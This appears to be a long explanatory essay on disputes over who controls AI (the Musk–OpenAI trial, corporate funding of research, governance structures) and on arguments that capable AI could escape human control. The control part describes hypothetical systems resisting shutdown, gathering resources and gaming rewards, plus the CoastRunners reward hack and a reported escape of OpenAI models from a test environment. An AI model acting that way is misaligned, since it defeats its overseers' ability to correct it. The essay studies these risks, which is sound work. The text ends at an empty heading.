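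The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the court also left open how far a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not cover his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge appointed a mediator for those claims in July.

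### Company money and the research agenda

OpenAI's founders worried mainly about political power, while other critics were more concerned about what companies were already doing to research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. From the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for research while publicly questioning the link between smoking and cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can improve a company's public image, influence universities' events and decisions, shape the questions scientists ask, and help the company identify sympathetic academics it can promote.

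Abdalla and Abdalla examined AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company. That establishes dependence, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The evidence on tobacco is much stronger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94% of those by authors with industry ties concluded it was harmless, against 13% of the others. Court cases also forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable evidence for AI, so their study is better read as a case for disclosing funding and comparing results than as proof that funding distorted research.

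Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise a mass walkout at Google in 2018 and later left the company, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that universities depended on large companies for more than funding. She wrote that deep learning succeeded because of data and computing power these companies already had, so universities that adopted it came to rely on them for tools and jobs. She compared this with the US military's influence on American science during the Cold War.

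She also warned that a public computing programme could make matters worse if it rented its machines from the same companies. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource did rely partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. In her account, a university might avoid offending a company without being told to. This is hard to test, because when researchers avoid a topic there is no refused paper to serve as evidence.

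### Google and Timnit Gebru

In late 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper or remove its employees' names from it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others, argued that ever larger language models consumed a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from text that nobody had checked, and produced fluent writing that people could mistake for understanding. Gebru set conditions, including that the company tell her who had objected, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused. Google refused and told her it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

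Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper only a day before its deadline. He said it did not meet the company's standard because it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of their literature review.

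Dean's criticism about energy had some merit because the paper repeated the mistaken 2019 carbon estimate. But Google did not publish the records that disproved it until April 2021, after Gebru had left. A reviewer could have asked for a correction without asking her to withdraw the whole paper.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021, so Google did not suppress its argument, and the dispute brought it far more readers. The dispute harmed the researchers, though. Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. One case can't show how often companies interfere with research, but Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had asked researchers on at least three papers not to present its technology in a negative light.

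### Rivals and open models

Competition is the usual answer to worries about market share, and these disputes produced some of it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Google's early lead did not turn into the monopoly that OpenAI's founders feared. Their decision to create a competitor probably helped prevent it, even though OpenAI later changed its form.

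The competing AI companies have financial ties to one another. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, while Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and also supply its computing power. Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, say that Musk appears to be the only private litigant to have challenged these alliances broadly, and doubt that his claims will succeed. Competition also does little to give outsiders the power to investigate AI systems, because a company that fears its rivals has an extra reason to keep its training methods secret.

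Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a better answer to that worry. In late 2026 the best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. Researchers can examine an open model without permission, and its owner can't take back downloaded copies. This weakens the argument that a few owners will control what AI can do, provided that the closed models' lead doesn't matter much. If the most capable systems could improve quickly or be used at once to gain power, even a short lead might be decisive. Open models also depend on companies that can afford to train them and can stop releasing them.

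### Structures meant to bind the owners

The rules at several leading companies give a few owners control, which weakens the remaining argument that a company's own rules can stop its owners from misusing their power. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

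OpenAI began with much stricter rules. *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the founders chose a non-profit so that the law would require them to put the public before investors. The emails only partly support this, because in November 2015 Musk had already suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it.

The old structure failed when it was tested in November 2023. The non-profit's board had legal control and used it to fire Altman, but the staff and the main investor, Microsoft, could take the company's value elsewhere. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

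In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to The American Bazaar. Later investment has reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. At the $852 billion valuation that AP reported in May 2026, the foundation's stake would be worth about $192 billion.

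The foundation's power no longer depends on the size of its stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions that let the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can also stop the release of a model.

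Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of these conditions in September. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five, presumed that it was meeting eight more because nothing suggested otherwise, and found three that it might be breaking. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. This is evidence that the structure can restrain the company, though OpenAI has not published why the models were delayed or for how long.

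The rest of the assessment is less favourable. Every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The conditions required a second independent director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one. The critics found no sign that the committee had its own staff. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. No public information showed whether the committee had known about the earlier warnings. When asked about safety researchers at the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company ensures safety.

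OpenAI's stated purpose is also vaguer than it once was. Its tax filings for 2016 and 2017 mention helping to "build safe AI technology". In Fortune (2026), the management professor Alnoor Ebrahim says the current missions of the foundation and the company don't mention safety explicitly, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for it. The charter, with its promise about concentrated power, was still on OpenAI's website in September. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reports that in April 2026 the company published new principles, in which it warns that a few companies could gain too much power from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

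Anthropic tried to settle who would control it before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Fortune's report on its October filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce that vote. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

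This protects strongly against investors who put profits before safety, because they can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. It protects much less against the founders. The trust could in principle use its majority on the board to replace the chief executive, but it has never faced anything like OpenAI's crisis of 2023. A trust without shares may also find it hard to resist staff and investors whose wealth depends on the company.

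Both arrangements shift some power from investors to a small group that the public did not choose. OpenAI's commitments are easier for outsiders to enforce, because it made them to two state attorneys general, who can act if it breaks them. Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, but its terms allow amendments.

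## The argument that highly capable systems could escape human control

People who argue over who should own the most capable AI systems assume that the owners will be able to control them. Some researchers doubted this long before deep learning. They worried that a machine much more capable than its makers could pursue a goal slightly different from theirs, and that the makers would notice too late to stop it. This argument doesn't assume that machines will hate people or become conscious.

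### Wiener's factory and Good's explosion

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. He concluded that machines can exceed their designers' limits and may act too fast for people to correct them. For example, if the machinery in a bottle factory maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener therefore argued that people who can't interrupt a machine should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

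He also warned that automation leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions, so they may not foresee the harm in time. He linked opacity to loss of control half a century before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a machine good enough at designing machines could produce a better one, which could do the same, and an "explosion" would follow. Good thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In a better-known paper of 1965, he called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

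In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that later writers usually leave out this condition. He also found that Good had changed his mind about the 1965 paper's opening claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover.

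### Five premises

Three later works developed these ideas. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, described behaviour that almost any goal would encourage. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter, published in 2008, that dealt mainly with how hard it would be to build a machine with the right goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the fullest version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Together they make the following argument:

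1. AI may come to exceed human ability in nearly every field.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
4. It is hard to state human values correctly as a goal for a machine.
5. A system that improves quickly could gain a decisive advantage before anyone corrects it.

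If all five are true, a system with a slightly wrong goal could cause a permanent catastrophe, and people might get no second attempt.

A general objection is that the argument has too many steps. Yampolskiy (2021), who believes in the risk, surveys objections to it in *AI Risk Skepticism* and quotes the writer Michael Shermer's complaint that such scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies". If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 50% each, it is 3%. The multiplication is right, but even a 3% chance of extinction would be a very large risk. The calculation also overstates how much the conclusion depends on each step, because people could lose control without a sudden leap in ability.

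### Doubts about timing

Bostrom expected machines to have large advantages over brains, because people can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory. Many critics in the 2010s accepted that such machines might be possible one day but thought they were too far off to be worth studying.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made the best-known objection of this kind. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared the fear of evil superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars" before anyone had landed there. His technical reason was that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from training on labelled examples, which were limited. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, but thought nobody could predict when it would come. Higginbotham (2016),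 in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he accepted robots might some day be intelligent enough to be a threat, and didn't object to other people studying the matter.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with the much harder task of building a machine with a will of its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in 2016 that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, citing a small poll of leading researchers. The strongest form of these objections is that research on controlling a dangerous system may turn out to be useless if nobody knows what such a system would look like.

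Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with an example from physics, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a confident expert can be badly wrong, but not that AI would arrive early. Experts can also expect a technology too soon, as physicists have for decades with useful power from nuclear fusion. Yampolskiy's better reply is that making AI safe might take even longer than building it, so a distant danger could still justify early work.

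Ng's technical reason soon stopped applying, because much of the later progress came from language models that learned from unlabelled text. Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years now looks much too confident, given how many kinds of intellectual work AI systems can already do. Slate Star Codex quotes one of the believers, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and many people to deny that it had happened. His forecast is hard to judge, because current systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but it was much closer than the sceptics' forecasts.

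### Intelligence without good intentions

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, illustrates the orthogonality thesis with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. A person like that would be very odd, but the idea is not contradictory. So we can't assume that a machine will adopt decent goals just because it is intelligent enough to understand them.

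The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't show that harmful goals are likely. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) made this point in reply to Yudkowsky's four-step version of the argument. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. The conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that AI has a real chance of being dangerous. Caplan found this claim plausible only because governments would build dangerous systems on purpose, and that prospect frightened him no more than the governments themselves did.

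Yudkowsky had warned against a similar gap in reasoning, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Likewise, a machine's ability to wipe out humanity isn't a reason to expect that it would, unless the argument also gives some account of the machine's motives.

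### Why a chess robot would resist shutdown

Instrumental convergence offers an explanation of why a system might resist human control. In Omohundro's example, a robot's only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Suppose it expects to play ten games a day for 1,000 days. An attempt to block the switch that takes a day of play and has a one-in-ten chance of working would still gain it about 1,000 games on average, compared with none if it lets people turn it off. Omohundro argued that the robot would also try to copy itself to other machines and protect its goal from changes. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it would want money for chess books and tutors.

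Bostrom's examples are more extreme. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two. In one, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. In the other, an AI has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

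Steven Pinker, a psychologist, thought such stories projected the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. In a 2014 discussion on the website Edge, he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being clever is different from wanting something. Yann LeCun made a similar argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. They held that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals that had to compete for mates and food, and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine. LeCun has often pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little wish to dominate others.

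Pinker's claim about means and goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, so he agreed with Bostrom on that premise. He and LeCun are also right that a machine need not have a lust for power, but instrumental convergence doesn't rely on one. Russell gave the example of a robot that only has to fetch coffee. It doesn't need a survival instinct to work out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, complained in its reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), that some of the critics on Edge had misunderstood the standard argument and had probably not yet read Bostrom's book.

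LeCun's better reply was that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct faults as they appeared. Omohundro doubted that safeguards would work if they conflicted with the main goal, because the machine would treat them as problems to solve. For instance, if its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden calculations. They therefore disagree mostly about whether people will be able to learn from small failures before a large one happens.

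The chess example also assumes a machine unlike real chess programs, which choose among legal moves and don't represent an off switch in their calculations. GiveWell notes that loss of control seems to require an agent, a system that considers possible actions in the world, predicts their results and picks the one that scores best. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, argued that people might first build very capable tools that don't work this way and could use them to prepare. Chess programs are good evidence that superhuman skill can be harmless, but weaker evidence that it would be harmless in systems designed to act on their own.

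### Russell and the wrong objective

Russell's version of the argument makes fewer assumptions about machines' goals. People give a system an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the system sacrifices that thing in optimising the objective.

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of water between farms and a river. People care about both, and the value to them is √f + √r, where f is the water for farms and r is the water left in the river. Its designers told it to maximise only f.

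| Water for farms | Water for the river | Score on the objective | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

A weak system that can only raise the farms' share from 20 to 50 makes people better off, and its designers would probably think the objective was fine. A stronger system with the same objective drains the river. The objective was wrong in both cases, so good results from a weak system are poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

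Designers could add the river to the objective, but they can't list everything that matters. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, whom Brundage quotes, imagined an AI told to keep people safe and happy that would "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". But Omohundro (2016), who accepts instrumental convergence, wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had seen no evidence that aligning a machine's goals with human values was extremely hard, although simple proposals tended to bring back the same problems in a more complicated form.

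Russell proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. In work he published with colleagues at Berkeley from 2016, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person knows whether the action is good and stops the robot only when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain of its objective, even wrongly, and weakens if the person makes mistakes.

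### How fast a lead could grow

If people could correct a faulty system after each mistake, the first four premises would describe an ordinary engineering problem. Bostrom thought they might not have time. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. At some "crossover point", the system itself would contribute most of the effort.

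The result depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and does all the work of improving itself, so that each year's effort equals its current ability. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the system's ability rises to 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the next four years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the figures are 2, 3, 4 and 5. If it rises with the square of ability, they are 2, 2.5, 2.9 and 3.2, and there is no explosion.

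Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in which a tiny difference determined whether the reaction died out or grew. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement sets off about 1,700 in total before the process stops. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. The comparison shows why steady past progress doesn't rule out a sudden jump, but it gives no reason to think that AI is close to that threshold.

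Brundage reports several doubts about this part of Bostrom's argument. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so it can't be improved all in one place, and a single project is unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a limit because problems grow exponentially more complex. He thought this could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their larger brains.

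The history of computer chess supports those who doubt that AI would overtake people suddenly. According to GiveWell, chess programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. But GiveWell also points out that human intelligence evolved from that of our ancestors in a fairly short time, and the difference gave people enormous power over other species, so a modest gain in intelligence could matter a great deal.

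Caplan sided with Hanson, and said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. They did, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Yudkowsky commented on the same post that he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed a very demanding conversation test, covering every human ability that can be revealed in an hour of talk, and life was still going on as before two years later. Language models have held convincing conversations for several years, and life has gone on much as before. They may not have met his strict condition, but progress has so far been more gradual than he expected.

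The leading companies have also stayed fairly close to one another in capability, with the best open models only some months behind, which fits Hanson's view better than Bostrom's. But Bostrom's prediction concerns the period after AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. Human researchers have done most of that work so far, so the record to date can't refute his prediction.

People could also lose control slowly. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told GiveWell that as opaque automated systems became more complex, people might lose the ability to understand them or intervene. If governments and companies used such systems for major decisions, people could lose control without any single system having a decisive advantage. GiveWell gives the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in American share prices that involved automated trading, as a small example of the danger.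 This version of the argument does not rely on the most disputed premise, but a slow loss of control would also give people more time to respond.

### Lanier's objection

In *The Myth Of AI*, the talk that began the 2014 discussion on Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to how the problem was described. He called the fear of machines taking over a "silly way of expressing anxiety about where technology is going" and thought it treated people as if they had no say in the matter. His main example was automatic translation, which depends on huge numbers of translations by people. If we say these people are helping the AI, he argued, we overlook that they are adding to the fortunes of whoever owns the computers. He compared this to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god but in practice serve an elite.

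Lanier is right that talk of what "the AI" will do can hide the people who choose its objective and decide to release it. A company shouldn't escape blame for a dangerous product by calling it an independent agent. But knowing who is responsible doesn't make the product controllable. Wiener's factory owner is responsible for his machinery but still goes bankrupt. Russell's version of the argument is also about a human mistake, so it is compatible with most of what Lanier says about responsibility.

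### What deep learning did to the argument

The early texts mostly imagined machines with a goal that somebody had written down. Good was a partial exception because, according to Barrat, his work on early neural networks led him to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky scorned such networks and compared the early faith in them to alchemy, about a decade before Rahimi used the same word. Yudkowsky also described a route to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combined system, and wrongly assume that it will be friendly. Critics now describe deep learning in fairly similar terms.

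Omohundro said his argument applied to neural networks as much as to any other design, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up petrol without ending up better off. He argued that a system that can improve itself would remove such faults and end up with a clear goal that it protects. This shows that inconsistency is wasteful, but not that training produces a system that detects the waste and rewrites itself. A language model's initial training rewards it for predicting text, and the resulting model can imitate people with many different goals without having any obvious goal of its own.

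Deep learning made the problem harder in another way. A programmer who writes down a goal can reread it, but training only rewards behaviour. The network may learn something that merely coincided with the right behaviour in the training examples, as the classifier in the LIME experiment learned to detect snow instead of wolves. If a capable system learned the wrong goal this way, its makers might not be able to find the error by inspecting its parameters.

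Language models also turned out to have learned a great deal about human values. When asked whether putting people in concrete coffins on heroin drips is a good way to keep them safe and happy, a model answers no and explains why. This can be interpreted in two ways.

The optimistic reading is that it greatly weakens the fourth premise. A network can learn from examples what people value, just as it can learn what a cat looks like, so nobody has to write those values down. Developers could then use a model's judgement to train or supervise other systems. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that earlier writers had treated specifying human values as a central difficulty and should admit that it had become much easier.

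Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. Older texts give this some support. GiveWell stated in 2015 that Bostrom and Russell were worried about a machine that intensely pursued a precise, flawed goal, not one that misunderstood people's wishes. A model that gives good answers about ethics may have learned to care about the right things, in whatever sense a machine can, or only to predict which answers people approve of. The two would look the same in most conversations.

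Both sides are partly right because the early writers described two problems: how to express human values in a form a machine can use, and how to make a machine pursue them. The first now looks much easier than they suggested, but the second remains open and depends more on what training does to a network than on philosophical arguments about ideal agents. Even the first may not be fully solved, because a model trained to judge outcomes could have weaknesses like those that adversarial examples exploit. A powerful system searching for high scores might find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

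### Who changed position

Geoffrey Hinton, who led the group that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. One reason was that identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then share everything they learn by combining the changes to their parameters, while people can only pass on what they know slowly, through language. He also adopted the argument about instrumental goals, saying that a capable system would find that more control helps it with almost any task.

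Bengio, who had suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a wall, told the US Senate in July 2023 that he now thought human-level AI could be between a few years and a few decades away. His earlier estimate had been between a few decades and a century. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long doubted that machines were near human thought, said the same year that recent systems had shaken his beliefs and frightened him.

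LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, did not change his view. He has continued to argue that language models cannot plan and do not properly understand the physical world, and that engineers can build safe objectives into the systems that replace these models. Ng also remained unconvinced that AI could cause human extinction.

The people who changed their minds did so mainly because of what new systems could do. Their views are therefore informative about the first premise and, to a lesser extent, about speed. They are less informative about whether a capable system would resist control, a question on which Hinton and LeCun disagreed despite having much the same evidence.

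## How long-term risk became a research subject

Before 2015, most people working full-time on the risk of losing control of AI were philosophers or independent researchers. GiveWell estimated that the two main groups, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. It also found that very few people with real expertise in machine learning were involved. By the end of 2017, researchers at Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley had turned parts of Bostrom's argument into problems they could study with experiments or proofs.

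### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind's three founders among the participants. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and others covered jobs, law and the timing of human-level AI. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

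The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence, which made it easy to sign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, but so did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who denied that superintelligence was a pressing danger. More than 11,000 people have now signed.

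A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone accepted Bostrom's argument. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories had accepted it, but thought the letter supported concern either way. If they had not, GiveWell reasoned, the experts best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. That reasoning is a little too convenient, since the signatures would support concern whatever the signatories meant.

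The risk was more explicit in the research agenda that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the technical work into four parts:

- Verification asks whether a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether those requirements were the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible could empty its container and collect the same dirt again.
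- Security covers deliberate interference by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after it starts running.

The agenda also covered systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of building them need not be high to justify some research now, just as home insurance is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. The comparison supports a modest budget if early research can reduce the risk. The agenda's topics in long-term control included systems that avoid shutdown or acquire resources because this helps with their task. It also reported that an expert panel convened by the field's main association in 2008 and 2009 was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still thought more research would be valuable.

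### Grants and principles

Musk announced a gift of $10 million within days of the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he explained, which was a stronger reading of the letter than some signatories would have accepted. In July 2015, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

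Three of the projects were about learning what people want by observing them. In another project, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions, so the programme also paid for research on opacity. MIRI proposed to build simple models of agents that don't resist correction. A planned Oxford and Cambridge research centre was to get $1.5 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

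Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, added the remaining $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Its staff praised the selection in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) but noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for that reason. The first grant programme for the subject thus involved fewer researchers in deep learning, the method that was changing AI, than it could have.

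The grant recipients presented their progress at a workshop in January 2017, just before a second conference, at Asilomar in California (Conn, *Beneficial AI 2017*, 2017). The Future of Life Institute had compiled a list of principles from existing reports, and participants revised the list in small groups and then voted on it. The institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). One was that designers should be able to ensure that highly autonomous systems act in line with human values. Another was that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

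Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but had reservations about the second of these. He agreed with it as a scientist, but thought it would distract from unemployment and terrorism by implying that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. The 90% threshold applied only to people who had accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI, so it is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thought. The principles had no means of enforcement.

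### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more to bring the subject into ordinary machine learning. The researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately avoided superintelligence. They thought that accidents could be discussed without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios led to imprecise speculation. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

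| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | Shut off its camera, because its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
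| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first two problems come from a wrong objective. The third, scalable oversight, arises when people know what they want but checking for it often enough is impractical. The last two come from the learning process.

Obvious fixes tend to fail. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but there are too many other things to list. If the designer penalises every change to the room instead, the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. Obvious fixes for reward hacking have similar problems. If a designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot may pour it down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

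Amodei and colleagues argued that these are not simply mistakes by careless designers. In their view, the problem deserves general study because the same causes, such as sensors that show only part of the world, recur across many systems.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a real example in December 2016. OpenAI had trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

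OpenAI's researchers had assumed that points would track progress in the race, which is the kind of mistake the cleaning-robot examples describe. But anyone watching could see the fault, and the program did nothing to hide it or to stop people from correcting it. The example supports the claim that objectives are easy to get wrong, but it is not evidence about whether a system would resist correction.

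### Learning from human comparisons

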